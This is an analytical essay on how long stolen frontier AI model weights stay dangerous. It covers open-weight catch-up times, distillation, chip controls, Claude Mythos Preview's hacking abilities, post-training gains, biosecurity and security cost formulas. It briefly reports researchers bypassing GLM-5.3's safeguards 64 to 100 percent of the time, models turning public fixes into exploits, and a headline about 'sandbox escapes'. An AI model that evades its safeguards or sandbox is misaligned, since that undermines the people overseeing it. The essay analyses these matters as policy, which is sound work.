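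The true lag for GPT-6 Astra may be a little longer than this. The Artificial Analysis index gave GLM-5.2 the shortest lag of any test in the first table. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though their own benchmarks put the earlier Kimi K3 above it. But even if Astra's true lag is twice as long, it is well below GPT-5's eight months.

The catch-up time is also measured from the day of release, although the weights exist earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. A thief who took the weights when training ended would have had them for almost two years before Meta published a model that matched GPT-4. For the model behind Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, they assume a delay of 114 days between the end of training and release. As catch-up times shrink, the months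 before release make up a larger share of the time during which no published model matches a stolen copy.

A thief who steals the best model in the world can expect a better one to come out within weeks, but it takes months before other people can download one as good as his. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together now release a frontier model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the period that ended in 2024.

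### Cheaper, and on smaller machines

A given level of ability also gets cheaper. AISI compared two pairs of models, each an open-weight model and its older closed counterpart, on the cost of tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, the cost per task fell from $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, to 28 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, which is about a forty-fifth as much. In the other, it fell only from $15.17 with Opus 4.6 to $6.12 with GLM-5.2.

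These are advertised prices, so they reflect how much profit each company wants as well as how efficient its model is. The tasks that both models always solve are also likely to be the easier ones. The discount is smaller close to the frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. Willison notes that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, the only model that scored higher, and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

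Falling rental prices for AI models reduce the value of an old stolen model even if no newer model has surpassed it. The thief still has to pay for chips to run it, and if an equivalent model rents for a few cents per task, running the stolen copy may cost more than renting.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on the best graphics cards for home computers matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Those cards have 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. The largest open-weight models are free to download but hard to run at home. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights, which take up about 1,000 gigabytes when stored at one byte each.

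Newer scores fit that estimate. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists at 35 billion weights, reached 144.9 points in February 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first closed model to pass that level, 11 months earlier. Compressed to four bits per weight, a model that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card, though the compression lowers its quality somewhat.

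Companies, governments and anyone else who can rent a few servers therefore get the equivalent of a frontier model first. People who want to run one privately on a home computer wait roughly a year, but a stolen full-size model would have been just as hard for them to run as its equivalent.

### Why the pace changes

Open-weight models catch up with a closed model in G/v months, where G is the closed model's lead in points on its release day and v is the number of points open-weight models gain each month. Both G and v change over time.

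Between July 2025 and April 2026, the best open-weight score on the ECI rose from 145.8 to 151.6, or about 0.65 points a month. GPT-5.5 Pro was then 7.8 points ahead, so at that rate open-weight models would have taken a year to match it. Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in July, and by August Cloutier and colleagues had found that it outscored a closed model newer than GPT-5.5 Pro, though on tests other than the ECI.

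Another forecast erred in the opposite direction. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index and expected an open-weight model to reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier.

#### Learning from rivals

Open-weight developers progress faster when they can learn from the leaders. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and sells a model built on it, and the others work out how it was done and copy it. One shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. A developer can get those outputs through the same paid service that ordinary customers use, without access to the closed model's weights.

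American companies and security agencies acted against distillation in the autumn of 2026. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes a dim period of more than two months that followed, in which Chinese developers released small, fast models but no flagships. Many observers took this as proof that the Chinese models had depended on distillation. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived, and Artificial Analysis said that releasing its weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3.

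佘 thinks this disproves the idea that Chinese progress rests entirely on distillation. Moonshot AI credits its own changes to the model's design. The release suggests that a good developer can keep up without easy access to its rivals' outputs, but a single release is little evidence of how much faster the developer would have progressed with that access.

Closed developers may have an advantage that rivals cannot copy through distillation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility of training models directly on user feedback, and describes this as the first clear technical area that closed developers could dominate. A company that publishes its weights does not see most of the ways people use them.

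#### Chips

More computing power speeds up the followers, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China partly to hold them back. The restrictions make training harder, and 佘 counts computing power and money among the Chinese developers' handicaps. But followers need less computing power than leaders did. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, and it came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. The ratio is rough because the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Better techniques account for part of the saving.

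A shortage of chips can also encourage a company to release its model's weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers because it did not have enough computing capacity to serve them. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, so it could spread much further than Moonshot AI's capacity allowed. Chip controls may therefore delay a developer's next model but also make the developer more likely to release its weights.

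#### Pauses and reviews

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. With a pause like this, Anthropic's current best model becomes obsolete later, but other developers can match it just as soon, because G/v does not depend on later closed models. If all the closed developers paused, their existing models would stay at the top for longer and open-weight models would draw closer to them. A pause would slow only the followers that use distillation, because they would have fewer new closed models to learn from.

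Checks before release can shorten the measured catch-up time. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, it reportedly did not cover open-weight models when it began. If a review delays a closed model by a month but doesn't delay its open-weight rivals, the measured catch-up time falls by a month. During that month, the closed model's weights are already on a server, where a thief could take them.

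#### The decision to publish

Catch-up times depend mainly on whether a handful of companies publish their model weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, including the one that matched GPT-4 after 16 months. In April 2026 it released a new model, Muse Spark, but kept the weights private. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark 155.1 points, more than any open-weight model had at the time. If Meta had published the weights, Gemini 3 Pro would have had an open-weight equal in under five months, and the lag would have dropped to about two months that day. Alibaba also withholds its largest Qwen models, selling access to them and publishing only smaller ones.

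Chinese companies now produce most of the leading open-weight models, which gives their government some influence over how soon open-weight models match the frontier. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on a list of AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, so as written it would probably slow publication only a little, though a stricter version could slow it a great deal. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind the frontier in December and the best Chinese one was 93 days behind, so without the Chinese models the lag would have been almost twice as long.

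## Is an overtaken model still dangerous or useful?

A stolen model is worth less to a competitor once something better comes out, but it can still help with an attack just as much as before. It becomes less dangerous only as other developers publish equivalents, software makers fix the flaws it could have found, and institutions prepare. These changes come much faster in software than in defences against disease.

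### Rank and ability

A stolen model's competitive value depends on how it ranks against other models, so each new frontier model lowers that value. A company that is far behind might still want the old model, to sell cheaply or train further.

A model's absolute capability is what it can do, regardless of what other models exist. An attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the target, not the best one available.

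Many criminals would settle for a model much weaker than the best. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task holds back most of the criminal economy. A moderately good model that criminals can run privately and use at every stage of a break-in may therefore help them more than an excellent one they cannot get.

This is a good reason to reject the idea that old weights are harmless because they are old. But the harm a thief can do with a stolen model is not the same as the harm the theft adds. Let H(c, d) be the harm an attacker can do with a model of capability c against defences of strength d. If the stolen model has capability s and the best free model has capability f, the theft adds

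H(s, d) − H(f, d).

The best closed model does not appear in this expression, so its release does not directly affect the added harm. It may affect it indirectly, because defenders can use the newer model to strengthen their defences, d. The added harm shrinks as f approaches s, or if the defences become so strong that neither model can do much harm.

Once the free model is as capable as the stolen one (f reaches s), the theft adds no further danger. But the world is more dangerous than before, because anyone who downloads the free model can now do as much damage as the thief.

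### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* starts from the fact that dangerous AI abilities spread. It responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep models that could cause catastrophes away from malicious users, partly by securing the models' weights.

Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time, and these get more and more expensive to train. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The first model with that ability may be very expensive to train, but later ones cost far less. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, so trying to prevent it by restricting access means controlling more people and machines every year.

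Toner illustrates this with uranium. Suppose advances in technology kept reducing how much uranium a bomb needs and how far it has to be enriched. At first, inspectors could watch a few large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is developing this way, although nuclear technology did not.

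She proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a frontier model shows what attackers will soon be able to do and when they can do it with widely available models. During that time, operators of power grids and water systems could learn about the new threats, software companies could build the new abilities into their defensive products, and governments could plan for recovery from a major attack. Toner, who says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, offers these measures only as a sketch.

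She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the public release of equivalent models, or researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier. On this view, securing model weights is worthwhile because it delays the spread of an ability, even though it cannot keep the ability secret forever.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made a more general case for this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". In the notation above, that means raising d while treating the available models as fixed. Their framework covers measures that avoid harmful uses, defend against them or remedy the damage. For a cyberattack, those might be restricting who can use a hacking tool, repairing the vulnerable program, and keeping a backup from which a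 hospital can restore its records.

A theft deprives society of the buffer, at least against the thief. If he takes a model on the day it comes out, he can attack before anyone has adapted to its abilities, whereas a year later he would face whatever defences people had built in the meantime.

Toner admits that the buffer could be too short or the necessary work too hard. She also worries that somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. Since then, the buffer for cyberattacks has shrunk, and one developer has shown how much an existing model can gain from further training.

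### Fixes, and what they give away

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to be used for securing important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This was close to a deliberate use of the adaptation buffer. By late May, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

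Public records show a similar surge. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations reported. The total was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the increase, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models with that much funding might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already searched, and raised four false alarms there.

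Each repair permanently removes a flaw that a thief could have exploited with a copy of Mythos Preview. He could not exploit it even with a better model, but programmers write new flaws all the time.

But a repair protects only those who install it, and publishing one shows attackers where the flaw was. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours, where this used to take weeks. A thief can therefore use a burst of published repairs to find flaws and attack anyone who updates slowly.

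An attacker no longer needs a stolen model to turn published security fixes into working attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. Firefox has about 200 million users. An attacker would still have to lure them to a malicious website, so a working attack is not in itself a disaster, but the experiment shows that Mozilla may have little time to deliver a fix after publishing it.

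### Old weights can learn new tricks

A thief can train a stolen model further, connect it to better tools or give it better instructions. Any of these can raise s, even years after the developer has finished with the model.

The best recent measurement comes from Z.ai, which improved its own model. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is done after the main training run, and here it was largely reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports a 50 percent improvement on Z.ai's internal coding test.

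The improvement in hacking seems to have been larger. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2. Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. CAISI and Z.ai may have set up the benchmark differently, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, post-training seems to have added more than 20 points to an already finished model.

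A state or a large company that stole a model could do similar work. A criminal group would struggle, because Z.ai needed skilled engineers, a lot of computing power and many training tasks.

80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* cites a finding by the security startup AISLE that models older than Mythos Preview can also discover many serious, previously unknown software flaws if given more computing power, better direction and more scaffolding (software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools). AISLE also claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that someone has already found may be much easier than finding it, so this second result is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do.

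As hardware gets cheaper, the stolen model also costs the thief less to run each year. But he gets none of the savings from newer, more efficient models unless he can shrink his copy.

All these methods also work on open-weight models, where many more people are trying them, so they raise f along with s. Improvement after training keeps an old stolen model dangerous, but it widens the thief's advantage over the public only if he improves his copy faster than everyone else improves the open-weight models. A state with a good AI laboratory might manage that for a while.

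### A copy of Mythos Preview stolen in April

If a thief had copied the weights of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, the value of the copy would depend first on how far ahead the model was. Anthropic initially had trouble measuring this because no public test of a model's ability to build attacks was hard enough.

Epoch AI later combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them on building attacks from known flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, frontier models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November. GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, was about three months ahead. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise found a significant improvement in attacks that take many steps. Mythos Preview was the first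 model to complete the whole attack on one of AISI's simulated networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

How good a model the thief gets depends on the exact date of the theft. Some testers had used an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which was only about as good as GPT-5.5. A thief who broke in too soon might have stolen that version.

| 2026 | What changed | What the April copy was worth to an attacker |
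|---|---|---|
| April | Selected defenders got Mythos Preview | The strongest known hacking model, without safeguards, against unprepared targets |
| May | Defenders had found over 10,000 serious flaws | Less against well-kept software, but more new fixes to exploit elsewhere |
| June | Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 came out | No longer the best model, but nothing free came close |
| July | Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 | Still a large lead over free models |
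| August | Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, then released its weights | A smaller lead, mainly in building attacks |
| September | Anthropic described GLM-5.3 as comparable in kind | Perhaps a modest lead |
| October | Disclosures of critical flaws surged | Many targets, but GLM-5.3 could attack them too |
| November | Mythos 5.2 came out | Two versions old, and much of its ability free to download |

The stolen model's value to a competitor fell most sharply in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better, and Claude Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model. A rival hoping to sell the stolen model now had to compete with the developer's better one. The stolen model lost much less of its value to an attacker, because it had no safeguards to get around.

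SecureWorld reports that three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, and that the company complied within hours. Nobody could have disabled a stolen copy this way. If the report is right, a thief could have used a model of this class during a period in June when paying customers could not.

Freely available models had not caught up with the strongest closed models by 26 June 2026. GLM-5.2, the best of them at hacking, was level with a closed model from February, and CAISI judged it "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Some people nevertheless thought that the danger had already spread, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote that day that freely available models had closed the gap.

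By mid-August Uren's claim was more plausible. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent on CyberGym, another test based on known software flaws. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached that test's ceiling, so similar scores on it are weak evidence of similar ability. On ExploitBench, where the top models are further from the ceiling, Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent. Mythos Preview was only modestly weaker than Mythos 5, so the April copy was probably still well ahead of GLM-5.3 at building attacks.

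According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks so that vetted security partners could evaluate the model. Anyone could then download the weights. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open-weight models are risky, but the finding about safeguards fits what AISI had seen in earlier open-weight models.

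It is less clear how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes GLM-5.3 as near Mythos Preview in Anthropic's results, not equal to it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so those were the best models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The thief may therefore have kept a lead into the autumn, though a much smaller one than in April.

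#### Would it have been a disaster?

The release of GLM-5.3 was a partial test of what a leak of Mythos Preview would have done. In October Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected a leak to speed up existing trends in cybercrime more than start something new.

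Widely used software then had a run of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive and turbulent change in how companies maintain software.

His comparison is flawed when applied to theft, because defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. A thief in April would have attacked software in which most of those 10,000 flaws were still undiscovered. A calm September is therefore weak evidence of what April would have been like, and it may even show that the defenders' head start worked.

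The lack of visible disasters is also weak evidence because, as 80,000 Hours pointed out, safeguards might be holding, attackers might be slow to change their habits, or most break-ins might not have come to light yet. A state that stole Mythos Preview for espionage would have tried hard to keep its break-ins secret.

But Lambert was discussing a leak to the whole world, and a theft usually benefits one group, which can attack only a limited number of targets at once. A single thief in April would probably have done less total damage than a public release at the same time, but gained much more himself.

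Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the new model is better at finding flaws. The release made the April copy even more obsolete, but it reduced the harm the copy could do only where defenders used the new model to find and fix flaws before the thief reached them.

### Biology changes more slowly

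A stolen model that could help someone make a biological weapon would stay dangerous for longer than one that could help someone attack software, because defences against disease take longer to put in place. Mozilla can write a fix for Firefox and send it to 200 million people, but a vaccine needs development, trials, factories and people willing to take it, and each new disease may need its own.

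The biological defences Toner suggests are slow to put in place. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. Most of these require laws, buildings or years of research. They also have to work against an attack that may come only once, whereas software companies learn from attacks every day.

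She thought that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun. OpenAI wrote in its safety report on Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. If that was right, the ability has had plenty of time to spread through later models. The Next Web reports that, in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biological and cyber tasks, and refused none of the risky biology tasks.

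Those results are too limited to show how long a thief's biological advantage would last. AISI warns that its measurements of cyber skills do not carry over to other abilities, and tests of biological knowledge leave out much of what an attacker needs. A model can produce an entire cyberattack, since the attack is software, but someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do delicate laboratory work. A novice might be unable to do that work even if a model explained it very well.

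These physical steps give governments something to control, as enriched uranium does. That bottleneck makes nuclear non-proliferation at least somewhat enforceable, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The bottleneck in biology is weaker because laboratories and DNA suppliers are common and mostly serve legitimate customers, but screening their orders would work equally well whether a customer had used a stolen model or a free one.

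Controls on the model itself work much less well once someone can run it privately, so the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that an approach copied from nuclear inspections is no longer enough.

An attacker may also need the model only once. If it gives him a workable plan for a pathogen, he can keep the plan after deleting the weights. A software flaw saved for later use becomes useless once someone else finds and fixes it, but the plan would keep its value until a vaccine, a treatment or better control of the materials made it fail.

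## How long do model weights need strong protection?

A developer probably needs to guard each frontier model closely for about a year after training ends. By then it will have newer models to guard, so it will need strong security for as long as it keeps building frontier models.

### When the window opens and closes

Model weights need strong protection from the point in training when they could help someone do serious harm, or when a rival would pay a lot for them. This is usually months before release (about four months for Claude Fable 5, by one estimate).

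The developer needs to protect the weights before it has test results, because a thief might take them during testing. RAND suggests that developers could protect any potentially risky model by default until someone has assessed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, also requires protection before release. A model rated "High", meaning it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, needs security controls during development. A model rated "Critical", meaning it could create a new kind of threat, needs full safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

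Model weights stop needing strong protection when somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same dangerous abilities, or when defences have improved so much that the stolen model no longer helps an attacker, whichever comes first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the term "defender's window" for something close to Toner's adaptation buffer. If defenders use that time well, the developer can stop guarding the weights sooner.

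A model can be dangerous in several ways, and theft stops adding to each danger at a different time. Suppose open-weight models match a model's hacking ability after seven months but its help with biology only after fourteen, and defences improve too slowly to matter. The developer has to guard the weights for fourteen months, because both abilities are in the same file.

### When to stop paying for security

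Strong security is worth its cost while the expected loss it prevents is greater than that cost. In symbols, a developer should keep it up while

(p − q) × L > C.

Here p is the chance that a thief succeeds in a given month under ordinary security, and q is the chance under strong security. L is the harm a theft in that month would do, and C is the monthly cost of the extra protection.

L starts to fall before any equivalent appears. If a free equivalent comes out eight months after release, a thief who steals the model on release day has it to himself for eight months, while one who steals it in the seventh month has it to himself for about a month.

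Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong security cuts the monthly chance of theft from 2 percent to 0.5 percent and costs $30 million a month. A theft on release day would do $10 billion of harm, and the harm halves with every three months' delay. At first the extra security prevents an expected loss of $150 million a month, five times its cost. It stops being worthwhile after about seven months, when a theft would do $2 billion of harm.

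By then, however, the company will be guarding a newer model, perhaps in the same data centre. Keeping the old model's weights behind the same defences might cost only $1 million a month. The company should then keep protecting them until L has fallen to about $67 million, which takes almost 22 months.

A company may also underestimate L, because much of the harm falls on other people. Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* points out that if the public never finds out about a theft, the company may face no consequences for damage to its users or to national security. A company that counts only its own losses will relax its protection too early, or never reach the strong level.

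Brundage aims to make stealing a model cost far more than recreating it. By that standard, a developer could gradually relax its protection as recreating the model got cheaper. The standard works well for a rival company, which could build a model instead of stealing one, but less well for a criminal group, which couldn't afford to build a frontier model.

### Other secrets with a limited life

Cryptographers use a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca to decide when to replace encryption that future quantum computers could break. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to install new encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, the work has started too late, because thieves can copy encrypted data now and read it when the necessary computer exists.

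The time that data must stay protected, x, may be a lifetime for medical records, but it is only a year or so for model weights. If a thief copies an encrypted model and needs ten years to decrypt it, free models will almost certainly match it by then. Fast obsolescence therefore protects weights against this kind of theft, but it doesn't shorten y, the time it takes to build the defences.

Officials who classify government secrets also have to decide how long to protect them. Under a 2009 US executive order, they set a date or event that will end the secrecy. If no earlier date is suitable, the default is ten years, but they can choose up to 25 years for more sensitive information. Model weights resemble a secret that ends with an event, because they need strong protection until an equivalent model is released.

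Under the same order, a leak does not automatically declassify anything. This makes sense for a government, because confirming that a leaked document is real can give an enemy new information. A thief of model weights, however, cares only whether he can download an equally good model. American law also sets no automatic end date for secrets about the design of nuclear weapons, so officials treat them as almost as durable as plutonium.

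### One short window after another

If OpenAI and Anthropic release equally often, their combined pace of one frontier model every 51 days gives each a new one roughly every three and a half months. Suppose each model's window lasts eight months, about as long as GPT-5 went unmatched. With a window of W months and a new model every I months, the average number of models a company has to guard at any time is

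W / I = 8 / 3.5 ≈ 2.3.

On the day the company releases a model, the previous one is three and a half months old and the one before that is seven months old. All three need strong protection. A month later the oldest no longer needs it, leaving the company two to protect until the next release, two and a half months after that.

| Protection window | New model every | Models to guard, on average |
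|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.5 months | 2.3 |
| 4 months | 1.75 months | 2.3 |
| 12 months (8, plus about 4 before release) | 3.5 months | 3.4 |
| 2 months | 3.5 months | 0.6 |
| 6 months (2, plus about 4 before release) | 3.5 months | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 3.5 months | 10.3 |

The second row shows that faster progress alone doesn't reduce the burden. If the whole field moves twice as fast, each window is half as long but new models arrive twice as often, so the company still has 2.3 models to guard. That number falls only if open-weight developers speed up more than the leaders do.

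This may have happened in the autumn of 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched GPT-6 Astra on one index after just over two months. If every window lasted two months from release, a company would have no released model to guard in the six weeks before each new release, but the next model would probably already be on its servers, fully trained. Including the months before release raises the average number of models to guard at once to 1.7. A company would have periods with nothing to guard only if open-weight developers matched its models so fast that the whole window, counted from the end of training, was shorter than the interval between models.

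Plutonium stays dangerous until somebody destroys it or makes it unusable, so a state's stock grows for as long as it keeps producing more. If model weights needed protection for as long, a company that made a new model every three and a half months would have 34 to guard after ten years. States can get rid of highly enriched uranium by diluting it, but slowly. Russia took from 1993 to 2013 to dilute 500 tonnes from old weapons into fuel for American power stations. An AI company can stop guarding an old model, without doing anything to the file, once someone else has published an equivalent.

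Once a model no longer needs strong protection, the company can run it on ordinary rented servers or let more researchers handle the weights directly. Brundage imagines a "security vs. convenience" setting that a company can adjust for each model, depending on how sensitive it is. The company still has to pay for high-security systems, however, because "there will always be some model weights we want to protect very well", as Brundage writes.

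### Strong security takes longer to build than a model lasts

SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale, may not be available when a model needs it, although the argument so far assumes that strong security is. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) reports RAND's suggestion that the necessary research and development could take as long as five years. Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, didn't know whether this was right and hoped it wasn't. A company that releases a new model every three and a half months would release 17 in five years.

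*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives a more optimistic estimate. Dean expects a company to need about 12 months to get from SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates, to SL5. But in his scenario the government makes this a top priority, and AI systems with superhuman cybersecurity skill help with the work. Security professionals he polled at workshops broadly agreed that SL5 would take government help, and agreed to some extent that it would take more than six months even with help at the highest priority.

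Even if the defences take only 12 months to build, that is longer than an eight-month window. If a company finishes a model that needs SL5 and only then starts building them, a free equivalent may be available before they are ready. The company might conclude that the defences weren't worth building. It could reason the same way about each later model and never build them. That would be a mistake, because the same defences would protect every later model, so their whole cost shouldn't be charged to one.

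A company should therefore start building SL5 at least one lead time before it expects to train the first model that needs it. It may not get much warning. In April 2025, OpenAI said that it had no models with Critical capabilities, and that it would halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Less than 17 months later, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A Critical rating doesn't necessarily mean that a model needs SL5. But if Astra did need it and RAND's figure of five years was right, OpenAI should have started in 2021, before it released ChatGPT.

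Cost is the main reason companies don't start early. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he says he has no well-calibrated estimate. A company that spent that much would fall behind rivals that didn't. He thinks commercial incentives might be enough to get companies to SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not to SL5. Brundage adds that the main burden is often lost speed, since researchers work more slowly when fewer of them can use the weights. He wants governments to pay for shared security research so that each company doesn't have to solve the same problems alone.

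Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes plans for "moonshot" research projects to find unusual ways of resisting the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched them.

### A security target with a two-month limit

Dean adds a time limit to RAND's levels. He defines a company's weights as secure against a class of attacker if the company has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt by that class to steal frontier weights in under two months.

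Defining security as the ability to prevent theft for a set period makes more sense for model weights than for plutonium, which would be just as useful to a thief who took a year to steal it. Frontier models are very large files, so a company can slow their theft by restricting how much data leaves its data centres. If the restriction stretches a theft from two months to a year, the thief may get a model that already has a free equivalent.

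The definition assumes, though, that speed matters a great deal to the thief. It does in Dean's scenario, because the stolen model speeds up AI research and a lead of a few months can grow. Speed matters less to a criminal who wants a model for hacking. If he needs three months to steal a model with an eight-month window, he still has it for five months before the public gets an equivalent. Under Dean's definition, the company he stole it from could still count as secure.

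The 95 percent figure applies to a single attempt. If an attacker gets a new and independent 5 percent chance every two months, the chance of at least one success is 19 percent over eight months, 26 percent over a year and 46 percent over two years. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that has held once is more likely to hold again. But more than one state may be trying, and a company with a new model every few months gives them all a reason to continue.

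The definition also leaves unclear when the two months begin. Operations in RAND's top class can take several years. If the two months begin with the first preparations, a company could meet the target while a state was still trying to gain access. If they begin when the new weights exist, the company has to withstand an attacker who may already have spent years preparing. The second reading is much harder to satisfy and closer to the real danger.

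### What developers have promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These frameworks set out which safeguards a company will apply to which capabilities. The three largest American developers have left themselves some room to do less if other companies do less.

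OpenAI's 2025 framework has the most explicit clause on lowering requirements. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

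The clause can apply before the protection window has closed. If a rival keeps its model closed but guards it badly, the public still has no equivalent, and a thief still gains a lot from stealing OpenAI's model. Only the condition about overall risk would then prevent OpenAI from relaxing its protection too soon. The promise to stay stronger than the other developer also requires little when that developer has published its weights, because any security at all would satisfy it.

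Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. The clause may not last in its present form, because the company was revising the whole framework as of August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

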